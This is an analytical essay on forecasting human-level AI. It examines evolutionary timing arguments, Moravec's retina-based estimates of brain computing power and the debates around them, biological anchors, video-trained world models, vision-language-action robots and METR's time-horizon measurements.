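Reasoning might also have evolved late because it was very unlikely to evolve at all. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. In one, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, which evolves on most planets with life. In the other, it evolves on only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Whichever is true, anyone able to ask how likely intelligence was to evolve will find that it did evolve on their own planet. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

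The speed of an evolutionary step doesn't show how likely the step was, as an example from Robin Hanson illustrates. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so nearly everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. In Hanson's example of a success, the three longest times are about 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. We couldn't tell from these times that one lock is normally a hundred times harder than another, and even a lock that takes a million years on average would look much the same.

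Human language and reasoning could be an unlikely step of this kind. A species that starts to study its origins soon after it evolves reasoning will always find that reasoning is recent. Brooks's timetable would therefore look the same whether reasoning was likely or unlikely to evolve.

Abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence, because human observers could exist even if those abilities had evolved only once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants have each evolved impressive intelligence since then, including the use of tools. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. The part that Brooks called hard has therefore evolved several times, but nobody has found a second species with human-level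 intelligence, the part he called simple.

The absence of other species with human-level intelligence doesn't prove that the last part of its evolution was hard, because humans may have prevented rivals from evolving. Humans took over the role of dominant tool user and, according to Shulman and Bostrom, wiped out their closest relatives. In slides for MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, Shulman leaves three possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily, it may be a hard step up from the level of a chimpanzee or a crow, or the lucky step may have come earlier, with an ancestral brain that happened to be easy to extend.

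Shulman and Bostrom do give Brooks's argument some support. They define a hard step as one that would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Their model of the timing allows at most one such step in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees split. That period therefore probably didn't include a long series of unlikely steps. But even one could ruin a forecast if engineers had to repeat it.

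They also discuss the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning about one's own existence that favours theories on which more observers exist. The rule makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily. But anyone who follows it and gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are, which is a good reason to be wary of the rule.

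### Etzioni's reply

Engineers could hardly repeat evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10<sup>16</sup>, and they thought that another century of improvement at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could skip much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. An engineer who departs from evolution's methods has no obvious reason to develop abilities in the order they evolved.

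The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had already questioned the order in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), a direct reply to Brooks. He argued that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research. Like Brooks, he wanted to study complete agents in real environments, but he proposed using programs he called softbots, which act in operating systems and databases. Softbots cost less to build and test than robots, and they let researchers avoid the mechanics of perception and movement, which he considered a distraction from the main problems.

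Building a softbot for the Unix operating system led his group at the University of Washington to study how to plan with incomplete information and how to alternate planning with action. A program that has to find a file before it can decide what to do with it faces both problems. A robot looking for a cup faces them too, but its builders also have to make the gripper work.

### Mathematics before housework

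Etzioni was giving advice about research rather than making a forecast, but later progress fits his view better than Brooks's. When Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of them. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In programming, Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, by the company's own count in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

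Robots have not reached that standard in the home. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company's robots can fold laundry and will go into a new home and "try to clean up the kitchen".

In December 2024 Erdil correctly predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. This is weak evidence against Narayanan's claim that the paradox has no predictive power, because Erdil also considered how much training data each field had, and that might have given him the same order without the argument from evolution.

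Housework has proved harder for engineers to automate than advanced mathematics, which supports one of Brooks's claims. But the machines that do the mathematics did not have to master housework first, which undermines his other claim. This is a serious problem for a forecaster who treats better robots as a sign that reasoning is about to arrive.

### Learning from what people wrote

*Language Models in Plato's Cave* (Levine, 2025) proposes that language models could skip the earlier steps because they copied some of the functions of human minds from text that people had written. Levine compares this to a very indirect way of "scanning human brains". If he is right, a simple training method can produce humanlike abilities in a model that did not learn in roughly the way people do. His proposal would also explain why models trained to predict video have not achieved as much. They have to work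 out from recordings of the physical world what people have already worked out and written down.

If Levine is right, the models draw on what people learned by being in the world and reacting to it. A written warning about hot stoves, for example, depends on someone having burned a hand. Brooks may then be right about a learner that starts from nothing, but not about one that starts with a large body of human writing. Writing, the most recent item in his timetable, let machines skip most of the earlier ones.

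A team at MIT has suggested a different account, the Platonic representation hypothesis. As Quanta Magazine explains it, very different models are starting to represent the world in similar ways because all their data come from the same world. On this view, a language model learns about the world through text rather than merely copying people. The two accounts overlap, since much of what people write is about the world, but they lead to different predictions about robots. A robot built on a language model should need little further training if text conveys most of the world's structure. But if text conveys only what people put into words, the robot will lack knowledge that people seldom write down, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

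NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* reports that robot models built on language and images still have to learn from robot data how to turn words and pictures into behaviour. This somewhat supports Levine, although NVIDIA was arguing for a competing design, and any robot would need some practice with its own body.

Copying text probably doesn't fully explain the results in mathematics and programming. Narayanan notes that chess programs get immediate and accurate feedback, while no one can grade millions of legal arguments that way. Computers can check many mathematical answers and run a program to see whether it works, so these subjects are closer to chess than to law. High scores in them are therefore weak evidence about reasoning in subjects where answers are harder to check.

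Brooks's claim may still hold for abilities that people have not written down and that computers can't easily check. Machines may need their own experience to learn these, as animals did. Forecasters trying to predict which abilities will come next would probably learn more by asking where machines can get examples and feedback than how long ago each ability evolved.

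## From the retina to the whole brain: Moravec's estimate of computing power

The history of animal life suggests an order in which abilities might appear, but it gives no dates. Moravec based his dates on computing power. He estimated how fast a computer must run to match the retina, a well-understood piece of nervous tissue, scaled that figure up to the whole brain, and asked when a computer that fast would be cheap. Each step produces a number, which makes the argument unusually easy to check.

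### The calculation

The retina is the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, with about 100 million neurons. Its output leaves through the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre signals a difference in brightness in one patch of the image, either across the patch (an edge) or over time (a movement). The retina processes about ten images a second.

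Moravec chose the retina because robot vision programs did a similar job. They needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and calculated as follows:

1. A million detections at 100 instructions each take 100 million instructions per image.
2. Ten images a second take 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
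3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

The first two steps compare a piece of tissue with a program that does similar work. The third assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. In 2000 Moravec called this a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

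The round answer also rests on rough inputs. In the same article he described the retina as two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, and allowed a few hundred instructions per detection. A disc of that size has a volume of about 0.03 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain only about 50,000 times larger. The smaller ratio and the extra instructions roughly cancel out, and he still arrived at almost 100 million MIPS.

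One of Moravec's two checks on the total was a comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency. One third or one three-hundredth would have been about as plausible, and would have supported an estimate ten times lower or higher, respectively.

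The other check estimated computing power from memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which again gives 100 million MIPS. However, the byte per synapse was a guess, and Moravec listed machines that are far from this ratio, such as audio processors and time-lapse cameras.

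### Volume or neurons

Moravec's estimate depends on which feature is used to compare the retina with the brain. A forecaster could just as easily scale up by counting neurons. Moravec's own 1998 figures were 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of 1,000. By that ratio, the brain's computing power would be 1 million MIPS, or 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second, which is a hundredth of his estimate.

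Anders Sandberg, a researcher who reviewed the article for *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), argued for counting neurons. He also thought the retina might be a poor sample of the brain, because it is highly optimised and has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This was a slip, because a smaller ratio between brain and retina would mean the estimate was too large.

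Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should maximize computing per cubic centimetre rather than per neuron. This argument is reasonable, and counting neurons is also an odd measure because more than half of them are in the cerebellum, a small part of the brain's volume. But Moravec conceded that extrapolating from the retina could give an error in either direction. Evolution may have packed the retina unusually densely because it must be thin and transparent, or may have found better designs elsewhere in the brain, where tissue doesn't have to be transparent.

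Sandberg also made an estimate without using the retina. He divided the cortex into about 10<sup>8</sup> small columns of neurons, each connected to 1 per cent of the others, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10<sup>16</sup> instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec objected that this counts the brain's internal activity rather than its results. The main advantage of starting from the retina's output is that a program that produces the same output has done the equivalent of the cells' work, even if nobody knows how the cells do it.

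The three methods give 10<sup>12</sup>, 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup>. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, so a hundredfold error in the estimate moves the forecast date by almost seven years if computing power doubles every 12 months, and by ten years if it doubles every 18 months. Moravec thought computing power was doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s. At that pace, a hundredfold error is tolerable in a forecast thirty years ahead.

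The price of computing has since fallen more slowly. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, assumed that it would halve every two and a half years. *Biological Anchors* (2022), the writer Scott Alexander's review of her report, notes that she admitted the recent halving time was more like three to four years. With halving times of two and a half to four years, the same hundredfold error shifts the date by 17 to 27 years.

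### The estimates and the hardware

Moravec's published figure rose tenfold at each revision, by the account in his 2004 recollections.

| Year | Method | Operations per second | When he expected the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Counting the brain's switching operations | 10<sup>12</sup> | In about ten years, with a programme on the scale of Apollo |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled up by neuron count | 10<sup>13</sup> | In a supercomputer before 2010 and a personal computer by 2030 |
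| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10<sup>14</sup> | In cheap machines in the 2020s |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power required rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998, but his predicted date for human-level AI hardly moved, because he found that computing costs had fallen faster in the 1990s than before. His later forecasts are therefore an exception to what Alexander calls Platt's Law, the joke that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years after it is made.

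Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence in 2020 and concluded that the brain probably does the equivalent of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> floating-point operations a second. A floating-point operation is a single sum or product of the kind that scientific programs and neural networks use, so it differs slightly from Moravec's instruction. Alexander explains the middle of the range as one operation per signal, with 10<sup>15</sup> synapses each passing on about one signal a second. Sandberg had assumed 100 signals a second per synapse.

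Moravec's figures from 1988 and 1998 fall within Carlsmith's range, while the figure of 10<sup>12</sup> derived from his own neuron counts falls below it. This mildly supports scaling by volume. But the range still spans a factor of 10,000, more than twenty years after the exchange with Sandberg.

Moravec forecast hardware progress well. His 1988 book, *Mind Children*, predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second before 2010. According to Moravec, several supercomputers had passed that speed by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech did so for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. By the time Alexander was writing, a Japanese supercomputer could do 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, a thousand times Moravec's highest estimate for the brain, but having a machine that fast had not been enough to produce human-level AI.

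### Whether Moravec predicted AI for 2010

Critics often say that Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with an invented conversation in which Moravec presents *Mind Children* and makes that prediction, so the dialogue is not evidence of what Moravec believed.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, called this an uncharitable reading in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He quoted the sentence he thought Yudkowsky had taken the date from, which describes the computing power for a humanlike machine as "available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010" and then in "a $1,000 personal computer by 2030". Christiano thought the book predicted large effects from AI between those years, with wide error bars.

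Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, passed on a reader's report that the relevant section is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. He then skimmed the book himself and found a forecast that a personal computer would have human-equivalent computing power within 40 years. He also found a description of a robot that would work alongside people "in half a century", or about 2038. The robot's reasoning would be astonishingly better than a person's, and its perception and movement would be about as good.

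These passages favour the later dates. In his 1998 article, Moravec also explained why a fast enough supercomputer would not suffice. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. In his view, humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have updated his argument between 1988 and 1998. That is possible, but the half-century figure was already in the 1988 book.

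But Moravec also gave an earlier date. In April 1998, when a reader of the article asked why nobody should spend heavily on supercomputers for AI, he answered that he was happy "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". That date passed without human-level AI. The remark was an aside in a discussion, but it is a clearer miss than his better-known 2010 prediction.

### Lizards, mice and monkeys

Moravec also used MIPS to predict when robots would reach a series of animal-like stages. In 2000 he expected the first "universal robots" to arrive perhaps by 2010. They would be as big as people, have lizard-like minds of 5,000 MIPS, and could be programmed for almost any simple chore. The mouse stage would need 100,000 MIPS, the monkey stage 5 million and the human stage 100 million.

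The 2000 article gives no years for the later stages, but in the 1998 discussion Moravec described them as "four decades of robot evolution". If the stages were evenly spaced, the mouse stage would come in about 2020, the monkey stage in 2030 and the human stage in 2040. Computing power that doubled every year after 2010 would have reached the human level by about 2024. The longer schedule suggests that he allowed time for programming as well as faster chips, and it fits poorly with his remark about 2020.

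One of Moravec's smaller forecasts was that robot vacuum cleaners would learn their way around a home and return to a docking station to recharge and empty their dust. Shops now sell machines that do all of this.

The lizard-like robot did not arrive by 2010, and a lack of computing power can't explain the delay. In 2000, Moravec's robot programs ran on a 1,000-MIPS Macintosh. Even if speed doubled only every two years, similar computers would have reached 5,000 MIPS by 2005. The robots that now fold laundry and try to clean kitchens are roughly what Moravec wanted from the lizard stage, but they are at least sixteen years late.

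The stages have also arrived out of order. The robots of 2026 already learn from examples, as the mouse-like ones were meant to, but they are not yet as reliable at simple chores as the lizard-like ones should have been. Perhaps 5,000 MIPS was too low an estimate for a lizard, or perhaps the computers were fast enough but nobody knew how to program them. Either way, knowing when computers would reach the estimated power was not enough to predict when the robot would arrive.

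### Whether computing power sets the date

Moravec thought that a lack of computing power had held AI back. Research computers stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and when their power rose after that, robots began to do things that had long been impossible. In the 1998 discussion, Hanson said that if progress depended on the power of each researcher's computer, funders could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

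Moravec replied with a simple model. In it, a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, AI needs 100 million MIPS, and computing power per dollar doubles every year, so AI arrives in year 20. If funders dismiss half the researchers and double the computing power of the rest, AI could arrive in year 19. If they keep only ten researchers, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. So his model included human research as well as hardware, though he had no figure for how much research AI would require.

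Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of examples, which were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Performance in these fields had followed computer speed, but many researchers had avoided them because they thought speed was the obstacle. They had chosen fields in which they thought programs lacked knowledge, and Hanson saw no reason for those to improve at the same rate. Moravec agreed that human intuition needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as speed, but he still thought that speed determined the rate of progress under current conditions.

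Yudkowsky's 2021 critique makes a more general version of this objection. In his view, the date of AGI depends on three things:

1. How much computing power is available.
2. How much researchers know about making AI.
3. How much computing power AGI would require, given what they know.

Moravec graphed only the growth in available computing power. The amount required for AGI should fall as knowledge grows, and AGI becomes possible when enough is available to meet the requirement. But nobody can chart how the requirement will fall. An estimate based on the brain gives the computing power used by an evolved design, which may be far from what an engineered design will need.

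Yudkowsky compares computation to electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year computers could first draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and he argues that they use computation just as differently. For example, a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. The chip can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn, but a brain can't speed up a task whose steps must follow one another. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that skilled designers could build a human-level mind with less computing power than the brain uses. Even if he is right, we still wouldn't know when designers will have that skill.

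His essay also answers the defence that evolution is so clumsy that engineers with equally powerful hardware should soon catch up. If that were true, he argues, supercomputers should already have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. Moravec's own forecast provides similar evidence, because the robots with lizard-like abilities that he predicted are late.

Alexander makes the same point by imagining a Victorian who wants to predict when spaceships will arrive. The Victorian notices that the Moon travels through space, measures how fast ships are growing, and calculates when one will be as big as the Moon, which with suitable rounding is 2052. The forecast relies on size because it is easy to measure, but spaceflight depended on learning how to build rockets.

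### The replies

Carl Shulman replied that computing power deserves the most attention because it has changed the most. Over the history of AI, it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on the software has grown by only a few orders of magnitude. More computing power also lets researchers run more experiments and makes new methods worth trying, so on this view Yudkowsky's second factor partly depends on his first.

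Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, asked whether old programs would match new ones if they had more computing power, for example whether the simple chatbots of the 1960s could compete with GPT-3 on any machine. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each method has a range within which extra computing power helps, and that new methods extend the range. If researchers find new methods soon after the necessary power becomes available, a graph of computing power can still be a fair guide to progress. Kosoy restated the idea but was somewhat suspicious of it, because it isn't obvious why very different methods should all fall on one smooth curve.

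Christiano tried to separate the effects of better hardware and better programs in chess. He estimated that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while modern hardware would have made that win more than 1,000 times cheaper. Hardware therefore looks much more important for reaching the 1995 standard of play. Programs look more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any hardware. General intelligence is more like the 2015 example, since forecasters want to know when machines will do something that no existing program can do. This weakens the case for relying on hardware alone, though Shulman may still be right that better hardware helps people find better programs.

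Christiano also objected to Yudkowsky's subtitle, which calls biology-based forecasting "The Trick That Never Works". Anyone who says a method doesn't work should compare it with another, and Christiano thought forecasts like Moravec's had done relatively well against the alternatives. Yudkowsky's argument may be sound, but he offers little to compare those forecasts with. He declined to name a year and said only that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050, which is too vague to score easily.

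Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, answered the comparison with electricity. As Alexander quotes him, he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI improved steadily as its power use rose, machines showed insect-like abilities at about the power use of an insect, and vision and speech started working as power use approached that of a human brain. He thought computing power came much closer to meeting these conditions. This is a better defence than resemblance alone because people can check the pattern. But the pattern is loose, since Moravec's lizard forecast was off by well over a decade, and forecasts based on it should have error bars at least that wide.

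Alexander took an intermediate position. He gave the biological estimates some weight because he found two things persuasive: Shulman's account of how computing power leads to new methods, and a comparison in Cotra's report in which natural and engineered systems usually differed in efficiency by only a few orders of magnitude. The estimates changed his view little, because Cotra's date was close to what he already believed.

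### Running a brain and training one

Moravec's calculation gives the speed needed to run a humanlike program, not the amount of computing needed to produce one. Training a neural network usually takes far more computing than using it once. Alexander suggests that Moravec didn't realise this, but Moravec wrote in 1998 that factories might train robots on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, and then copy the results into each robot. He didn't include this training in his forecast dates.

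In a 2020 report, Cotra started from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power and considered six ways to estimate the training required, which she called biological anchors. The lowest uses the computing that a brain does during childhood and adolescence, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The highest uses all the computing done by animals' nervous systems over evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup>. She weighted the anchors, allowed for cheaper chips, better methods and larger budgets, and estimated a 50 per cent chance by 2052 of "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

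The anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, yet the final date is fairly stable. When Alexander changed the weights, growth rates and budgets to match his own views, the median moved only to about 2065. As with Moravec's estimate, exponential growth turns large differences in computing into modest differences in years. But changing the inputs doesn't test whether the model has the right form. If AGI depends on a discovery that computing power doesn't produce, all of the dates could be wrong.

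Language models now allow a partial test of the lowest anchor. At Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a brain does about 10<sup>23</sup> operations in its first thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations to train GPT-4, which is about 200 times as many, and about 20 times Cotra's figure for childhood and adolescence. The ratio of 200 is only a rough guide, because Moravec counted instructions in efficient vision programs, and one of these may do more or less useful work than one floating-point operation.

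GPT-4 could state more facts than any thirty-year-old, but it lacked general intelligence. A lifetime's worth of computing was therefore not enough with the methods of 2023. People may need less because evolution has already shaped their brains, because they learn more from each experience, or both. If better training methods could close that gap, the computing power needed for general intelligence might fall a lot, but we could not predict when from measurements of the retina.

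## Computer vision and robot learning today, and whether their gains carry over

Moravec expected faster chips to lead to machines that see and move well. Researchers who make a similar case today focus more on what a machine learns from than on chip speed. They think language models will be held back because they are trained on a great deal of text about the physical world but don't interact with it.

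### A Turing test for animals

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether a judge could tell its conversation from a person's. Zador, Escola and colleagues proposed an "embodied" version in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the living animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates.

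In discussing this test, Zador and colleagues quote Moravec on how recent abstract thought is. They infer that matching animals' perception and movement is "the bulk of the work" in developing general AI, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller. They also expect that once a system reproduces the behaviour of one species, adapting it to others, even humans, may be straightforward.

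Without this test, the argument from animals had no result that could count against it. The argument would gain support if engineers built a convincing artificial mouse and then needed only small changes to turn it into a convincing monkey, but would be undermined if every species took years of new work.

The last step is still the weak one, because real mice and beavers can do everything the tests based on them require without having general intelligence. The paper's appeal to how recently abstract thought evolved has the same weakness as Brooks's timetable. Its other reason for expecting a short last step is more promising. Zador and colleagues think that the circuits controlling sensing and movement already have, in some form, adaptability, flexibility and the ability to generalise from a few observations. Biologists can study this, although "in some form" leaves open how much is missing.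 The paper only speculates that copying those circuits would help with higher-level planning.

It gives no date for passing the test or for general intelligence, though it predicts that AI will transform society over the coming decades. According to the paper, no system was close to passing in 2023. In a contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador still listed problems that animals have solved and AI has not. He noted that even the simplest animals live for years without supervision.

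### World models learned from video

Yann LeCun, one of Zador's co-authors, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. He thinks a machine needs a world model, a program that predicts what the world will be like after an action. A machine with a good one can plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. He doubts that a language model can learn such a model from text. Brown University (2026) reported that he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS."

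His argument is partly about the amount of experience, as The Next Web's headline *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* suggests. In that article he says AMI's video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen, which he regards as common sense learned from watching.

The best published evidence for his approach comes from his time at Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, with LeCun among them, built a world model for a robot arm as follows:

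1. They hid parts of each video and trained a network to predict what was missing. The network did not have to predict the missing pixels, only a list of numbers that describes them. It could therefore learn the path of a moving object and ignore details nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.
2. After more than a million hours of internet video, they kept that network fixed. They trained a smaller one, on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, to predict how the description of a scene changes after a given movement.
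3. To make an arm do something, they gave the system a picture of the desired result. The system compared the predicted results of possible movements with that picture, made the most promising movement, looked again and repeated the process.

A million hours is about 114 years of video, so the system learned nearly everything from watching and very little from robots. Assran and colleagues then tested it in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each. The robot arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. On the other tasks, success ranged from 25 per cent for grasping a box to 100 per cent for moving the hand to a given point.

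The developers ran these trials themselves, and there were few of them, but the results are good evidence that a machine can learn something about acting from watching. People chose the system's goals and, for the longer tasks, supplied pictures of the stages along the way. In the example of the cup near the edge of a table, the system could work out how to move the cup, but a person would have to decide that it needed moving.

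The team also attached the video network to a language model, and the combination set records for models of its size on several tests of answering questions about videos. The team considered this surprising because the network had been trained without any text. But these tests mainly measure whether the model understood the video, so better scores don't show that training on video improves reasoning about contracts or mathematics.

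### Spatial intelligence

Fei-Fei Li created ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped start the modern boom in computer vision, and co-founded the company World Labs in 2024. In her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025), she argues that AI's next frontier is spatial intelligence, which links perception, imagination and action. A driver uses it to judge the gap between a bumper and a kerb. Li calls it "the scaffolding upon which our cognition is built" and thinks people rely on it even for the most abstract topics.

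As evidence, she cites discoveries such as the structure of DNA, which Watson and Crick found by rearranging metal plates and wire until the parts fitted. This shows that spatial reasoning can help a scientist, but not that all reasoning depends on it.

Li also reported that the best models combining text and images rarely did better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, or at mentally rotating objects. She presents this as a shortcoming of AI, but she also says the same models already excelled at reading, writing and research. So a machine can do well at some kinds of mental work with very little spatial skill, whatever that skill contributes to human thought.

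Li and LeCun both want world models but disagree about how to build them. Li wants a model that generates a full world people can view and explore. V-JEPA 2 avoids generating pixels, an approach that *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. So researchers have not settled whether a machine must be able to generate a scene to understand it.

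Neither Li nor LeCun gives a date for general intelligence. Li calls robotics an "ambitious mid-term horizon" and expects the most important scientific uses to take longer. She predicts meaningful advances within the next five years, according to TMTPost's *Fei-Fei Li Lays Out Vision for Spatial Intelligence and Hybrid World Models*. LeCun has indicated that AMI may have no product for about five years, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI's first public release is May 2028, and it gives a 15 per cent chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

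The best-known advocates of perception and embodiment don't claim that general intelligence is near. They argue that machines will need to see and act, and that current systems do both badly. A forecaster who cites them to support an early date relies on the first claim but ignores the second.

### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

The robots that Physical Intelligence has taught to fold laundry use a different design, the vision-language-action model. It learns mainly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, many times over, and training adjusts the network until its movements resemble theirs. Suppose such a robot receives the instruction "put the cup in the sink":

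1. A camera photographs the scene. The program cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. The program splits the instruction into words or parts of words, and turns each of those into a list of numbers too.
3. A transformer processes all the lists together. Each list picks up information from the others, so the one for "cup" comes to reflect the patches that show the cup.
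4. The network converts the result into a movement. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early model of this kind from 2023, divided each component of a movement, such as how far the hand shifts to the left, into 256 levels. It then output the numbers of the levels in the same way that a chatbot outputs words. Many newer models have an additional network that produces a short stretch of smooth motion at once.
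5. The motors carry out the movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle starts again.

Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from huge collections of text and pictures, a stage called pretraining, rather than with an untrained network. They then train it further on recordings of robots. Such a model has learned what cups look like, and that dirty ones go in the sink, before it controls a motor.

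Google DeepMind tested two versions of RT-2, both the same size, with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The version trained from scratch on robot data succeeded in 9 per cent of tests, while the pretrained version succeeded in 44 per cent.

This is the kind of experiment needed to support a claim about carry-over, and it found a large effect. But it showed gains carrying over from language and pictures to robots, while the forecasters' argument depends on gains carrying over from seeing and moving to thinking. And if robots have improved partly because language models have, a forecaster who treats better language models and better robots as separate signs that general intelligence is close is counting some of the same progress twice.

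Testing whether gains carry over from robotics to general reasoning, as the forecasters assume, would take another experiment. Researchers could train two identical language models, then train one further on a large amount of robot data and the other on an equal amount of extra text. If the model trained on robot data became better than the other at planning a budget or proving theorems, that would be evidence that learning to move helps with thinking. The trials of RT-2 and V-JEPA 2 can't settle this because they measured success on robot and video tasks.

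### Whether scores in different fields rise together

A less direct way to look for carry-over is to compare the pace of progress in different fields. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, makes this comparison possible with a unit called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a system is expected to complete in half of its attempts.

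To measure it, METR mostly pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. It then runs the AI system several times on each task, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time the system spends working, and a system can still fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

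Those tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025 METR extended the comparison to other fields, using other people's benchmarks and data.

| Field | Time horizon in mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, science questions and mathematics contests | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer by looking at the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
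| Tesla's self-driving software | Roughly similar to programming | About 0.6 doublings a year |

A horizon that doubles every four months becomes eight times as long in a year, while one that doubles 0.6 times a year becomes only about one and a half times as long.

The data behind these comparisons are much weaker than METR's data on software. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human time for each task, so METR estimated it. The driving figures relied on Tesla owners' reports of when they had to take over. The only robot manipulation tasks were short and simulated, so they are weak evidence about an hour of housework. METR itself considered the result for any one benchmark noisy. The horizon levels are also out of date, at least for software. In May 2026 METR added a model with such a long horizon that METR warned readers not to rely on measurements above 16 hours.

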